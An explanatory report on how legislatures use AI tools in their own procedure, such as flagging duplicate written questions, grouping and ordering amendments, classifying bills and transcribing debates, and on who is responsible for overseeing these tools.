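# How Parliaments Can Oversee the AI Tools Used in Their Own Procedure

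## How a legislature runs its own business, and where AI tools are used in it

A legislature adopts the rules for its own debates, employs the staff who apply them and settles most disputes about them itself. Over the past few years, many legislatures have started using artificial intelligence software in this work to sort amendments, find duplicate questions, classify bills, transcribe debates, translate documents and advise on procedure. The general name for such software is an algorithmic support system, or "AI tool" for short.

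AI tools have no vote and hold no office, but members may debate amendments in groups that a tool proposed, or rely on a record that a tool drafted. Somebody therefore has to answer for whether the tools work properly. Some people would leave that job with the officials who already run the chamber. Others would give it to a committee of members, write limits on the tools into the chamber's binding rules, or bring in an independent auditor.

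### Who decides what in a chamber

The plenary, the full meeting of all members, adopts the rules of procedure by vote, and a majority can usually change them. Some countries call these rules standing orders. Each newly elected German Bundestag adopts its own rules at its first sitting, while the standing orders of the British House of Commons stay in force until the House changes them.

The presiding officer, a speaker or president whom the members elect, applies the rules and settles disputes about them. The clerks, part of the permanent, non-partisan staff known as the parliamentary administration, know the precedents and advise the presiding officer on what the rules allow. Their advice is not binding, but a presiding officer with several hundred amendments to get through will follow it on nearly all of them. A tool that changes what the clerks see can therefore affect the presiding officer's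 decisions even if the presiding officer never opens it.

A governing board of members, such as the bureau of a French chamber or the House of Commons Commission, controls a legislature's money, staffing and contracts. The board usually leaves daily management to a secretary general or chief clerk. Legislatures therefore tend to treat buying software as an administrative decision, even when the software will be used in procedure.

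Committees are small groups of members that examine bills and hold inquiries, for which they can call witnesses and ask for papers. They use these powers mostly on ministers and rarely on the chamber's own offices.

### One amendment, from tabling to the vote

Suppose a government bill on renting gives tenants two months' notice before an eviction, and a member wants four. She drafts an amendment replacing "two" with "four". Even at this stage, her assistant may ask a chatbot for the wording, or the chamber may offer its own AI drafting software.

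She then tables the amendment, which means formally submitting it before a deadline. Staff number it, check that the words it would replace are in the bill, and publish it. Software can do part of the checking. The Italian Senate has a program named Linkoln that recognises references to legislation, according to a survey by COSAC (2026), the conference of EU parliaments' European affairs committees.

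The next step is to decide whether the amendment is admissible, meaning that it meets the rules and may be taken up. An amendment usually has to concern the subject of the bill, and many chambers refuse one that reopens a point they have already settled. There are also financial tests, such as Article 40 of the French constitution, which bars members from proposing amendments that would reduce public revenue or create or increase a public charge. Clerks study the text and make a recommendation, and the presiding officer or a committee chair decides. An AI tool can flag an amendment that seems to be off the subject or that closely resembles another. To detect a resemblance, it can use a similarity score, a number that measures how alike two texts are. Some chambers then debate only a selection of the admissible amendments. In the House of Commons, the Speaker makes this selection when a bill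 returns from committee, and does not give reasons.

By now two colleagues have tabled amendments to the same line of the bill. One also wants four months, and the other wants six. Staff group the three amendments into a single debate, and the grouping affects when each member speaks and what the debate seems to be about. Parliaments already report using AI at this stage. Both French chambers told COSAC that they use it to sort and classify amendments, and the Italian Senate has a system, GEM, that processes them semi-automatically.

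The next step is to put the amendments in order. Chambers generally work through a bill from beginning to end, but they need a separate rule for amendments that would change the same words. A common rule, which the European Parliament uses, is to vote first on the amendment that departs furthest from the original text. The chamber therefore votes on six months before four. If six passes, the two amendments for four fall without a vote. If six fails, a single vote can settle both of the others, because they are identical. It is easy to see which amendment departs furthest when they differ only in a number, but ranking rival definitions of "tenant" takes judgement, and a tool that compares texts could propose the order.

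The members themselves then vote. A member who faces four hundred amendments in an evening votes from a list, often with a line of explanation beside each number. Her party's staff may have used a language model to write those lines, and in a multilingual chamber she may be reading a machine translation. After the vote, speech recognition can produce the first draft of the record, and staff work the successful amendments into the bill. In *The role of AI in parliaments*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, lists software for this last step among the possible applications of AI. The software would match amendments and votes to the right bill and show the resulting changes.

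### Parliamentary autonomy and the free mandate

Parliamentary autonomy is a chamber's right to run its internal affairs without control by courts or government. In England it rests largely on Article 9 of the Bill of Rights of 1689, under which no court may question proceedings in Parliament. Under Article 40 of Germany's Basic Law, the Bundestag elects its own president and adopts its own rules. The limits on this right differ by country. The French Constitutional Council reviews a chamber's rules of procedure before they take effect, and a member of the Bundestag can bring a dispute about her rights as a member before the Federal Constitutional Court. In many countries, a member who thinks the chamber wrongly rejected her amendment can seek a remedy only within parliament. Similarly, a court or regulator that could examine a software tool in a ministry may have no power to examine the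 same tool in a parliament.

The free mandate is the principle that nobody can instruct elected members how to do their work. Article 38 of the Basic Law frees members of the Bundestag from orders and instructions and leaves them answerable to their conscience, and Article 27 of the French constitution makes any binding mandate void. Parties press their members to vote one way, sometimes very hard, but the vote remains legally the member's own. It is less clear how far the principle covers a member's tools as well as her votes. On a broad reading, the administration cannot tell her which software to use to help her think, just as it cannot tell her which newspaper to read. A chamber still has some control over members' software, because it issues their devices, runs the network and often pays the bill.

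### Tools of the administration, of members and of the government

Responsibility is easiest to trace for the tools that the administration runs, because the chamber has bought or built them, staff operate them, and a named office can at least in principle switch them off. The Danish parliament has given its administrative staff Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, for daily work. A chamber has less control over such products than it seems to, because the supplier controls the underlying model. In May 2026, officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome to compare their experience with AI. One of those parliaments had seen a commercial model switched off with little warning, according to the organisers' account in the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026). AI can also enter a parliament without a decision to buy it. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024) already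 noted that generative AI was appearing in software that parliaments got from outside suppliers.

Members and their assistants also choose tools for themselves. When they or the chamber's staff use tools that the institution has not approved, such as a private chatbot account, this is usually called "shadow AI". The political scientist Beatriz Rey (2026) points out in *From Shadow to Institutional AI* that a consumer chatbot has no access to a committee's own records, so an assistant who drafts a memo with it is working outside the institution. Confidential text can also leak through such tools. The Spanish parliament told COSAC that it has to train staff not to upload non-public documents to platforms that may use them to train their models.

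The officials in Rome were fairly relaxed about shadow AI. They took it as a sign that official tools do not meet people's needs, and several parliaments had found it more effective to offer a supported alternative than to forbid other tools. This is based on administrators' experience rather than measurement, and it probably holds better for staff than for members. An employer can offer a better alternative and also issue instructions, as the Polish Sejm did in November 2025, when its chancellery adopted binding rules on employees' use of AI tools from any source. Members' free mandate makes it awkward to instruct them, and few chambers have even tried persuasion. Only seven of the 36 respondents to COSAC's survey had trained members as well as staff in the use or implications of AI. Some members now buy AI tools themselves, and the IPU reports that this has left some institutions with unexpected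 procurement responsibilities.

The government also uses its own AI tools to read parliamentary texts. The French tax administration built a language model, LLaMandement, to summarise amendments for the officials who prepare the government's position on them. Such a system plays no direct part in the chamber's procedure, but it affects how fast ministers can respond to large numbers of amendments, which the opposition may have to read by hand. The parliamentary administration has no authority over it, and members can scrutinise it only through questions and inquiries, as with anything else a ministry does.

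A member may draft an amendment with a private chatbot before the chamber's software sorts it and a ministry's model summarises it for the minister who will oppose it.

### How common the tools are

In its 2024 survey, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) reported that 29% of parliaments were using AI, up from 10% in 2020, when nearly all use was experimental. In July 2026, the IPU gave a preliminary figure of 88% for the next edition of the survey.

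The samples look comparable in size. For the 2024 edition, 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries responded between October 2023 and January 2024. The final 2026 report came out in mid-November and covers 118 chambers in 89 countries, according to Rey (2026) in *Governance, Data, Technology*. The 88% figure predates that report and comes from incomplete data. The respondents also vary between editions, which the IPU has named as one likely reason its digitisation figures change.

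What counts as "using AI" is a bigger difficulty. The 2024 figure is worded in two ways that make different claims. In the summary, 29% of respondents reported that AI "was becoming more widely adopted in their parliament"; further on, 29% of parliaments are using it "in some form or other". The questionnaire for the new edition, the IPU's *World e-Parliament Survey* (2025), had separate lines for institutional use, ad hoc use by members and ad hoc use by staff. A parliament with no AI tool of its own, but with a few members who use chatbots, could truthfully answer yes to one of them. The IPU published the 88% figure without specifying which answers it counted.

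COSAC's survey offers a rough check on the IPU's 88%, since the two surveys' deadlines fell within a week of each other in February 2026. COSAC asked a narrower question, whether the EU's national parliaments and the European Parliament had developed or adopted AI tools to support their work. Of the 36 that replied, 17 used external or commercially available tools and 12 had built their own. Finland's parliament and the European Parliament had done both, so 27 had tools, or 75%. Four more were considering adoption and five had no plans. The EU's share is lower than the IPU's figure, though one would expect the EU to be ahead of the world, because the IPU found in 2024 that a country's income was the best predictor of how digitally advanced its parliament was. This suggests that the 88% includes a good deal of informal use, although the evidence is indirect and different chambers answered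 the two surveys. AI use has clearly grown strongly since 2024, but 88% is a poor estimate of how many parliaments run AI tools as institutions.

Even COSAC's narrower question did not clearly separate chambers that had AI tools from those that did not. Twenty-seven chambers said they had such tools, but 30 went on to describe what their tools were for. The Czech Chamber of Deputies, which was still "considering" adoption, selected both drafting and research as purposes.

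Most of the uses that chambers reported to COSAC are office work. Eighteen chambers named drafting or summarising documents, 16 research or information retrieval, and 14 translation. Eleven mentioned transcription in their own words, though some of their systems were still under development. Far fewer reported tools close to the legislative process. Five ticked the analysis of legislative proposals, and five, not all the same ones, described software that helps to process legislative work, such as the French and Italian systems for amendments. For most chambers, transcription is still the use closest to a procedural decision, so a high adoption figure is a poor measure of how often AI affects such decisions.

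When asked about the main challenges or risks, 26 of the 33 chambers that answered named accuracy or reliability. Data protection and legal or ethical concerns came next with 22, then budgets with 16 and the lack of tools suited to parliamentary work with 11. Only seven named a lack of technical expertise. The benefits they reported were mostly easier work processes, named by 25, and time saved in drafting or research, named by 24. These are the chambers' own impressions, and the Danish parliament said its tools were too new for it to know.

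Parliaments have adopted AI faster than they have set rules and responsibilities for it. In the 2024 survey, only 14% had internal rules or procedures on AI, and Rey quotes an admission in the final 2026 report that accountability "remains largely unaddressed". The Italian Senate told COSAC that AI could be misused for procedural obstruction, a risk not listed among the preset answers. A member who once needed a team of assistants to write a thousand amendments can now produce them in an afternoon, and the chamber will want software to sort them.

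## How an AI tool can change a procedural result

Members of the House of Commons send ministers thousands of written questions every year, and they may not repeat a question that a minister has already answered. The clerks of the Table Office, who receive the questions, have to spot the repeats. According to a House of Commons Commission reply in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), an AI feature now lists any earlier question that is at least 80% similar to a new one, and staff then decide whether the rule applies.

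The tool cannot refuse a question, but it can influence the clerk's decision. A clerk who sees an old question beside the new one will ask whether the new one adds anything, but may let it through if the tool shows no old question. Most AI tools in parliamentary procedure have this kind of indirect effect.

### Similar wording and the same question

The Table Office finds the tool helpful for spotting identical or nearly identical texts. However, two questions can have nearly the same text and ask for different things. Suppose one member asks, "To ask the Secretary of State for Transport, how many bus routes in Derby have closed since January 2024," and another submits the same question about Luton. 18 of the 19 words match, so the questions are 95% similar on a simple count of shared words, but the answer about Derby is no use to the member who asked about Luton.

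A word count can also miss a repeated question. After the same formal opening, a third member asks "what number of bus routes Derby has lost since the start of 2024". This repeats the first question, but only 13 of its 21 words (62%) match, so the earlier question would not appear on the clerk's list.

The Commission's reply gave no formula, and the Commons tool may well use something better than a word count. Many current systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Such a system would probably recognise the reworded question about Derby. It might still place the Derby and Luton questions very close together, because they have the same subject and differ in a single name.

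A missed duplicate makes a department answer the same question twice. A false match is worse for the member, who gets no answer if the clerk accepts the match. The House can reduce either error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. Raising it to 90% would show staff fewer false matches, but the tool would miss more duplicates.

### The errors that staff do not see

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new questions are duplicates. The tool flags 45 of them and wrongly flags 19 of the other 950 questions. Staff therefore see 64 flags, of which 45 (70%) are correct. The five missed duplicates are among the 936 questions without a flag.

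Staff who keep a record of their decisions can work out the 70%, but to work out that the tool finds 90% of the duplicates, they would also need to know about the five it missed. Checking a small sample of the unflagged questions would tell them little. If they checked 100 of the 936 at random, they would have about a 57% chance of finding none of the five.

An overall accuracy figure would not help much either. The tool in this example sorts 976 of the 1,000 questions correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would sort 950 correctly. The 70% also depends on how often members repeat themselves. If only ten of the 1,000 questions were duplicates and the tool made errors at the same rates, it would find nine and wrongly flag about 20, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

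The real error rates for the Commons tool are not public, and the Commission did not give them when the member asked about accuracy. Staff still use older tools such as Parliamentary Search, which may catch some duplicates that the new one misses. The new tool certainly influences which questions staff examine for repetition, but a wrongful refusal because of it is only a possibility.

### Grouping amendments

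Amendments are harder to compare than questions because a single word can reverse their effect. In the renting bill, one amendment changes two months' notice to four, and another might change it to one. The texts differ by one word, but the first helps tenants and the second helps landlords.

The IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025) collects parliaments' designs for AI systems rather than measured results. In it, Italy's Chamber of Deputies describes a tool that compares amendments by meaning. For each amendment, the tool lists the others that score above a fixed similarity threshold, with their scores. Staff use the lists when they write the statements explaining which amendments are inadmissible.

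The Chamber wants to treat similar amendments alike, which is fair to the members who wrote them but can also spread a mistake. If a clerk wrongly decides that one amendment is off the subject, the tool will list others like it, and the same reasoning will seem to fit them all. The Chamber expected a few false matches and concluded that people would have to check. But it proposed to judge the tool by how much time it saved, how quickly staff identified similar amendments, and how satisfied they were. None of these measures would reveal a similar amendment that the tool failed to list.

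The Italian Senate has used its amendment system, GEM, since 2016. *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (Araco, Battistoni and colleagues, 2025), an analysis that the Senate itself published, reports that Senate staff handle about 150,000 amendments in an average parliamentary term. One part of GEM, called Similis, measures how alike the amendments are, groups similar ones and marks each group with a colour. Without it, staff would have to compare every amendment with every other, and 1,000 amendments make 499,500 pairs.

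The groups matter because, under the Senate's rules, identical amendments share one debate and one vote. Staff also look for amendments so similar that adopting one would make the other unnecessary. If staff wrongly accepted two amendments as equivalent, a senator's proposal might not get a separate vote.

Similis works very well on short amendments that share many words, but Araco and colleagues say that tests found it less effective on long-winded texts or those with a varied vocabulary. The Senate has since tried an alternative, CLAMSE, which uses a language model. With Similis, senators who draft in stock phrases will probably have their amendments grouped correctly more often than those who write in their own words.

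Even a tool that makes no mistakes depends on settings that somebody chose. In a design from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, also in the IPU collection, software groups amendments by meaning or by their effect on the bill, and the user can change the number of groups. The same 200 amendments could thus make five broad groups or 40 narrow ones, and neither would be wrong. The software must also regroup the amendments whenever a new one arrives, so a late amendment from one member could move another member's amendment into a different group. The grouping matters little if it only helps staff to read the amendments, but much more if it sets the timetable for debate.

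The evidence from France is thinner. The COSAC survey does not explain how the two chambers' sorting of amendments works or how staff use it. *Une feuille de route pour intégrer l'IA au travail parlementaire* (Bourgoin-Verdier, Bouligny et al., 2026), a study published shortly afterwards for the French think tank Fondation Jean-Jaurès, found that neither chamber offered an AI tool to members or their assistants. It described the Senate's work for its own administrative staff as first developments. Both accounts can be true if only back-office staff use the sorting, perhaps on a small scale. The sorting could affect which amendments the French chambers debate together, but neither source documents such an effect.

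The French Senate has a reason to want such tools, because senators tabled an average of 11,170 amendments a year in the sessions from 2019–20 to 2024–25, up from 4,928 a year in the 1990s. The Senate is also testing a model that compares amendments with its drafting rules and suggests corrections to staff. The Italian Senate has a similar experiment inside GEM. A correction of style can easily change the substance, for example if "may" becomes "must", and the member might then have to defend a text she did not write. Neither chamber has reported such a case.

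### When the order of voting decides the result

Italy's parliament votes first on the amendment furthest from the original text. Verrigno (2026), in *Quando il Parlamento incontra la "tecnica"*, traces this rule to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who hoped it would stop members from quarrelling about whose proposal came first. When an amendment is adopted, others fall if they contradict it or if it already covers their content.

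Because of this, the order can decide what becomes law. Suppose a bill sets a fine of 100 euros, and three amendments would make it 500, 300 or 200. The chamber has 100 members in three blocs. Bloc A, with 40 votes, wants a fine of 500. Bloc B, with 25, wants 220. Bloc C, with 35, wants to keep it at 100. Each bloc prefers the fine closer to its own figure and votes for any amendment it prefers to the original text.

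| Amendment | A (40 votes) | B (25 votes) | C (35 votes) | Result if the chamber votes on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | for | against | against | fails, 40 to 60 |
| 300 | for | for | against | passes, 65 to 35 |
| 200 | for | for | against | passes, 65 to 35 |

The order of voting changes the fine even though members' preferences stay the same. If the chamber starts with the amendment furthest from the text, the amendment for 500 fails, the one for 300 passes and the one for 200 falls, so the fine is 300. If it starts with the nearest, the amendment for 200 passes and the other two fall, so the fine is 200.

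In this example, the usual rule also produces a fine of 300 when most members would prefer 200: blocs B and C both prefer the lower fine, and together they have 60 votes. Bloc B could get a fine of 200 by voting against 300 and waiting for the vote on 200. If every bloc thought ahead like this, the fine would be 200 in either order. But members can only think ahead if they know in advance the order of the votes and which amendments will fall, so they need a reliable list even more than members who vote on each amendment as it comes.

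A tool is unlikely to put 200, 300 and 500 in the wrong order, and somebody would notice if it did, but it can more easily make mistakes with words. The Italian Senate's rules sort the amendments to each article by type: first those that delete the whole article, then those that replace it entirely, then those that delete part of it, replace part of it or add to it, and finally those that insert new articles. To propose an order, GEM identifies the words that an amendment would change and what it would do to them. This method can fail when an amendment is oddly drafted. For example, if a member words a deletion as a replacement, a program that relies on the wording could put it in the wrong place.

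Staff check GEM's proposed order before the Senate prints it, but they have little time. Araco and colleagues say that staff sometimes have to arrange thousands of amendments within a few hours, often at night. In 2015, while GEM was still experimental, staff used it to order almost 83 million machine-generated amendments in three days. In a 2021 comparison, the Senate's algorithm ordered amendments better and faster than several machine-learning alternatives. The analysis does not include the scores, so it is hard to tell how many corrections staff still had to make.

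The Senate's design for automatic ordering, in the IPU collection, allows staff to adjust the list in the light of "political evaluations and considerations", so the final order depends partly on judgement, even with fixed rules. The design also counts a small number of manual adjustments as a success, but staff might make few adjustments because they have no time to check the list. Italy's Chamber of Deputies similarly planned to judge its ordering software partly by the share of amendments that staff drag to the right position.

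In one part of its system, the Senate is testing generative AI, software that produces new text, to predict how a bill would read if an amendment passed and which later amendments would then fall. An error could take an amendment off the voting list when it should still be voted on, or leave one on the list after it has fallen.

Italian staff use software to prepare the order of real votes, and the example of the fine shows that a different order can produce a different law. But there is no known case in which a tool got the order wrong, staff did not notice and the result changed.

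### Classifying bills and sending them to the right people

Legislatures label bills by subject so that people can find them. Since 1992, the Italian Senate has labelled every article of every bill using TeSeo, a thesaurus of more than 3,000 terms. In 2021, researchers trained a neural network to suggest labels for new texts, using 24,000 articles that staff had labelled over twenty years. Officials approve the suggested labels before publication.

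According to Araco and colleagues, the system passes the experience of older staff on to younger colleagues. It could also pass on their habits. Araco and colleagues also note that people classify differently, especially with so many terms to choose from. Brazil's Federal Senate, which designed a similar tool, warned that its past records contained many examples of some subjects and few of others, and a model generally learns the common ones better. A wrong label could make a bill harder to find, for instance for a member checking whether a colleague has already proposed the same thing.

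Classification would have a stronger effect if a chamber used the labels to choose the committee that examines a bill. A bill on what landlords may do with tenants' personal data could go to a housing committee or a justice committee, and the two would probably call different witnesses and propose different changes. The Italian officials do not report using TeSeo for this purpose. The German Bundestag told COSAC that it uses automated tagging and classification, but the survey does not link this to committee referral either.

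Brazil's Federal Senate has also designed a classifier for budget amendments. The member explains in writing what the money is for, and the software uses only this explanation to suggest where the amendment belongs in the budget. She then chooses from a list. The Senate expected similar budget items to be hard to tell apart, and a member who chooses hastily could attach her amendment to the wrong programme.

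Brazil's other chamber, the Chamber of Deputies, has a suite of AI tools called Ulysses. It supports work ranging from analysing bills to communicating with citizens, according to Franklin De Vrieze of the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports parliaments abroad (*AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*). The Chamber also gave the IPU a design for software that routes members' requests. Members ask the Chamber's legislative consultancy to draft or research bills, and its experts work in groups that specialise in different subjects. The software reads each request and suggests up to three suitable groups. A member of staff checks the suggestions and sends the request on.

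If a suggestion scores above 90%, however, the software sends the request automatically. Few parliamentary tools are designed to act before a person has looked at their output. The percentage is also easy to misread. In the Commons tool, 80% measures how similar two texts are, whereas here 90% appears to be the model's confidence in its suggestion. A confidence of 90% means the model is right nine times out of ten only if past results confirm it, and the Chamber's design does call for periodic accuracy checks.

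Routing happens before the member tables her bill, so it does not affect whether the bill is admissible. A wrong choice would mainly delay her or leave her with a draft from people who do not know the subject well, which could still matter close to a deadline. De Vrieze observes that standing orders rarely anticipate algorithmic support, so the member would probably have no rule to rely on if she complained. The design shows that the Chamber intended routing to be automatic, but not how often this happens or how often it goes wrong.

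### The official record

Speech recognition affects the record of a debate, which people may rely on long after the vote. Since *Pepper v Hart* in 1992, British courts have been able to consult ministers' statements in Hansard, the official record, when a law is ambiguous. A presiding officer's ruling can also become a precedent, and later clerks will look up its wording.

In Italy's Chamber of Deputies, software transcribes the audio in segments of about five minutes. Staff correct each segment, join the segments and review the whole text before publication. The Chamber warned that the software might make mistakes with dialects and with words missing from its training material, such as "COVID-19" at the start of the pandemic. The Italian Senate is also switching to speech recognition, and puts a speech online within 40 minutes of delivery.

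For Estonia's system, Hans, Araco and colleagues cite an estimated error rate below 5%. If a member speaks 130 words a minute, a 5% error rate would mean about 32 wrong words in a five-minute speech. Most would be obvious or harmless, but a missing "not" could turn a minister's promise into its opposite while leaving the sentence grammatical. Staff correct drafts because errors are a known problem. A mistake could still survive into the official record and affect a later ruling, but these sources give no example of this.

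Summaries are harder for AI to produce than transcripts. The Italian Senate has tried using generative AI to draft its summary reports, in a trial that did not affect the published record, and has so far found the results unsatisfactory. A good summary report has to identify each item of business, note when someone else takes the chair, and put the speakers in the right order. A model can produce a readable account of the arguments and still get these details wrong.

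### Advice on procedure

A tool that advises on procedure can be wrong even if it interprets every rule correctly, because chambers also follow customs that aren't in the rules. *Protecting parliamentary procedure*, a theoretical paper on AI and institutional memory, describes how much clerks know from experience alone. They may keep only private notes of their advice, or none, and much of what they know is lost when they retire.

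The paper gives an example from the Legislative Council of Victoria, in Australia. The Council's standing orders required the President to open a sitting with the Lord's Prayer. From 2016, the President also read an Acknowledgement of Country, a statement recognising the traditional owners of the land. This became accepted practice, but the Council did not add it to the standing orders until 2022. If a new clerk had asked an AI tool in 2021 how to open a sitting, and the tool had only the standing orders, its answer would have left out the Acknowledgement. The omission would have been embarrassing but would not have changed a vote. Omitting a custom about who speaks first, or about when the presiding officer allows a late amendment, could matter more.

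Chile's Chamber of Deputies has designed tools that come closer to a formal decision, as part of a platform called CAMINAR. One assesses whether a bill is admissible, and another works out what kind of majority the bill needs, which in Chile depends on its subject. To use the second tool, a member or official enters the text, and the software answers using a database of laws and regulations and the language model's general knowledge.

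An AI tool that gives a wrong answer about which majority a bill needs could directly change the result. Suppose a chamber of 100 members votes 35 to 25 in favour of a bill. The bill passes if it needs a simple majority of those voting, but fails if it needs a majority of all members, which is 51.

In its description for the IPU, the Chilean Chamber warned that the tool might misread a law because it did not understand the context, and said that a person would always have to check its answers. The Chamber counted accuracy as a measure of success only "when correctness can be determined", which is sensible because experts can disagree about a constitution. The description explains what the Chamber wanted the tool to do, but it includes no test results and no case in which a presiding officer followed bad advice from the tool.

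## The view that existing lines of responsibility are enough

Some people argue that parliaments need no new body to oversee AI tools, because somebody already answers for every decision that a tool can influence. If the Commons tool shows a clerk a false match and she accepts it, the mistake is hers, just as it would be if a colleague had misremembered an old question. She answers to the head of her office, who answers to the chief clerk or secretary general. That official answers to the governing board, and the board answers to the chamber. Members answer to voters for what they table, whoever drafted it.

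The people in this chain can also act on a bad tool directly. They can change a threshold, retrain staff, cancel a contract or switch the software off the same day, whereas an outside supervisor would usually have to ask them to do it. Clerks also understand parliamentary custom and context better than software specialists do, and judging whether a question repeats an older one depends on both. A new supervisor could weaken responsibility, because a clerk who relied on a tool that a committee had approved would have an excuse for its mistakes.

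Clerks already have discretion that probably matters more than the tool. When the Table Office doubts whether a question meets the rules, it sends the member a "card", an invitation to discuss it. Two senior clerks told the Procedure Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the office used to card 25% of questions, but carded 15% in the 2024–26 session and 6% in the first weeks of the next. The rules had not changed, but the office had more questions to process and chose to query a smaller share of them. On its busiest day, when 800 questions arrived, a 25% rate would have meant 200 cards and a 6% rate 48. If the House trusts the office with that choice, it is fair to ask why it should not also trust the office with software that lists similar questions.

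The chain can also bring a matter to a political decision when one is needed. The same clerks told the committee that members could submit unlimited questions electronically during long recesses, and that one member had submitted 340 at the end of a recess. In September the committee recommended a limit. The journalist Josh Self (2026) reports in *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* that the government promised a motion in November, and that the House administration was ready to apply the limit soon after a vote. The Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty objected that a committee with a Labour majority had proposed the limit and a Labour government had accepted it.

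The Table Office added the duplicate tool to its own processing system to help apply an existing rule, without taking it to the House. The tool and a limit on questions can both reduce the number of questions that reach ministers, but only the limit goes to the House, because it changes a rule.

The line of responsibility between members and voters is the hardest to check. The Procedure Committee wants members who draft questions with AI to keep full responsibility for the content, according to UK Parliament's *Procedure Committee proposes overhaul of the Written Parliamentary Questions system* (2026). Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, took the same position on questions that staff submit for a member, in evidence that UK Parliament published. But the Table Office takes it on trust that the idea for a question came from the member. Voters can blame a member for a question she tabled,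 but they cannot see who or what wrote it.

### What the international guidelines add

The IPU and the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) have published guidelines that largely keep this chain of responsibility and add procedures to it. Under the IPU's *Strategic actions towards AI governance*, a parliament can either assign AI to an existing board or create a dedicated one. The board approves the AI policy, manages the budget for AI development and supervises each project. An ethics committee, which may be an existing data committee with a wider remit, handles ethical problems.

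If the Table Office had proposed its duplicate tool under this scheme, the office and the IT unit would first have filled in a questionnaire about the problem they wanted to solve and the case for using AI. The IPU's *Risk management* guidance provides further questionnaires for when the tool is being developed and when it is in use. The later checks matter because a tool that did well in a trial can get worse when members change how they write or a supplier updates the model. Life-cycle management is meant to keep somebody responsible for a tool from the first proposal until the parliament retires it. Its weakness is that the office that wants the tool gives the first account of its risks.

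The WFD's earlier *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, edited by Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024), contains the work of 22 experts from 16 countries. It recommends that a parliament agree on a minimum level of accuracy with everyone concerned before it accepts a tool, and that it consider false matches and missed matches separately. For the duplicate tool, clerks and members might have agreed that at least nine out of ten flags must be right. Fitsilis and colleagues knew of no parliament that had set such a minimum, or that regularly monitored and evaluated its AI systems.

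The two schemes give elected members different roles. The WFD guidelines call for an ethical oversight body that includes lawmakers, experts and other stakeholders, or for an existing committee to do this work. The IPU's governance scheme brings together executive boards, lawyers, IT staff and the offices that will use the tools, and mentions members only as people to inform about the policy. Yet a separate summary for members, the IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, lists "exercising oversight of AI implementation in parliament" among their responsibilities, without explaining how they should do it. A parliament could solve this by making its governing board the AI board, since elected members already sit there. Staff would still handle the questionnaires and life-cycle checks.

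The IPU has also published a scale on which parliaments can rate themselves from level 0 (no policy) to level 5. Williamson (2025) designed it, in *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments*, mainly for parliamentary leaders and senior IT staff. Pilot projects begin at level 2, but enforcement and transparent reporting appear only at level 3. Williamson also accepts that a parliament's technology may be two levels ahead of its governance. The scale is useful for planning, but nobody outside the administration has to confirm the rating.

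### Who is responsible in practice

The COSAC survey asked EU parliaments whether they had a team, unit or designated staff responsible for AI. Of the 36 that replied, 15 had given the task to an existing department, 10 had a dedicated team, three were considering one and eight had nobody responsible. A dedicated team isn't necessarily a sign of better oversight. The Italian Senate, which has some of the most developed tools, relies on an existing department. It is more worrying that two of the eight with nobody responsible, the parliaments of Malta and Sweden, reported using AI tools. Malta's uses included analysing legislative proposals. The general chain of responsibility still applies in both parliaments, but a member with a complaint about a tool has no obvious office to take it to.

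Of the 25 chambers that described what their teams or departments do, 22 develop AI tools or coordinate their use, 20 draft internal guidelines or strategies, and only 12 advise members or committees. Testing the chamber's own tools was not among the preset answers, and COSAC's summary of the chambers' additional comments does not mention it. The figures therefore show that most of these chambers have put somebody in charge of AI, but not that anybody measures how well the tools work.

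The Polish Sejm has gone further than most in instructing its staff. Its binding rules of 14 November 2025 have an annex with examples of permitted and forbidden uses, but they do not cover members. When it replied to COSAC, the Sejm was still considering whether to set up an AI team. The French Senate has adopted a charter for the ethical use of AI in senators' work and its administration. COSAC reports the charter's purpose but not whether it is binding.

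Existing procedures may also fit some software badly. The German Bundestag told COSAC that its internal administrative processes did not reflect the general-purpose character of generative AI. A chamber can test how well transcription software transcribes, but a general assistant is much harder to test because staff will use it for tasks that nobody thought of when the chamber bought it.

The British parliament has given all its officials such an assistant, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In a November 2025 answer, republished as Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025), the House of Commons Commission said that nobody keeps records of how people use it. If a clerk asked the assistant whether an amendment was in order and acted on a wrong answer, she would still be responsible, but her manager might have no record of the exchange to examine.

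Some elected members take part in these arrangements. Nusrat Ghani MP's *Speaker's Steering Group on AI in Parliaments established* (2025) announces that the Speaker has set up a steering group on AI, chaired by one of his deputies. Two committees of members also considered the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence guidance for Members*. These roles give members a say in policy, which is different from checking how a particular tool performs.

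The European Parliament is trying to bring members' own use of AI inside the institution. In July 2026, it was testing EPGenAI Hub, a platform that would give members and staff approved access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the rollout could begin in September. About 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of staff, were already using AI every day. Several committee chairs had complained that members and assistants were using it to draft amendments. The signs included a surge in amendments needing translation and occasional references to laws that did not exist.

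Even with an approved platform, a member can table an amendment that cites a nonexistent law, and she would have to answer for it herself.

### Two questions about one tool

On 18 May 2026, a member asked the Commission in question 2113 whether the Table Office used AI to review or card written questions. Nick Smith, the Labour member who answers for the Commission, replied on 29 May. According to the text from UK Parliament, he said the office had added the duplicate tool to its processing system that month, but he did not mention cards.

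Twelve days later Farrah Bhatti, the head of the Table Office, told the Procedure Committee that the office cards duplicate questions and that members usually withdraw them. She said the tool was certainly helping. She also described a member who had tabled 16 questions in one day, seven of which repeated that member's own earlier questions. She did not say how many of the seven the tool had found, and the committee moved on to recesses without asking.

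Outside the committee, the tool had become a partisan issue. In The Spectator Australia's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026), a Conservative source complained that AI was now stopping questions and accused the government of avoiding scrutiny. The complaint was misdirected, because the tool belongs to the House, not the government. Existing lines of responsibility are less useful if even people in politics do not know who is responsible.

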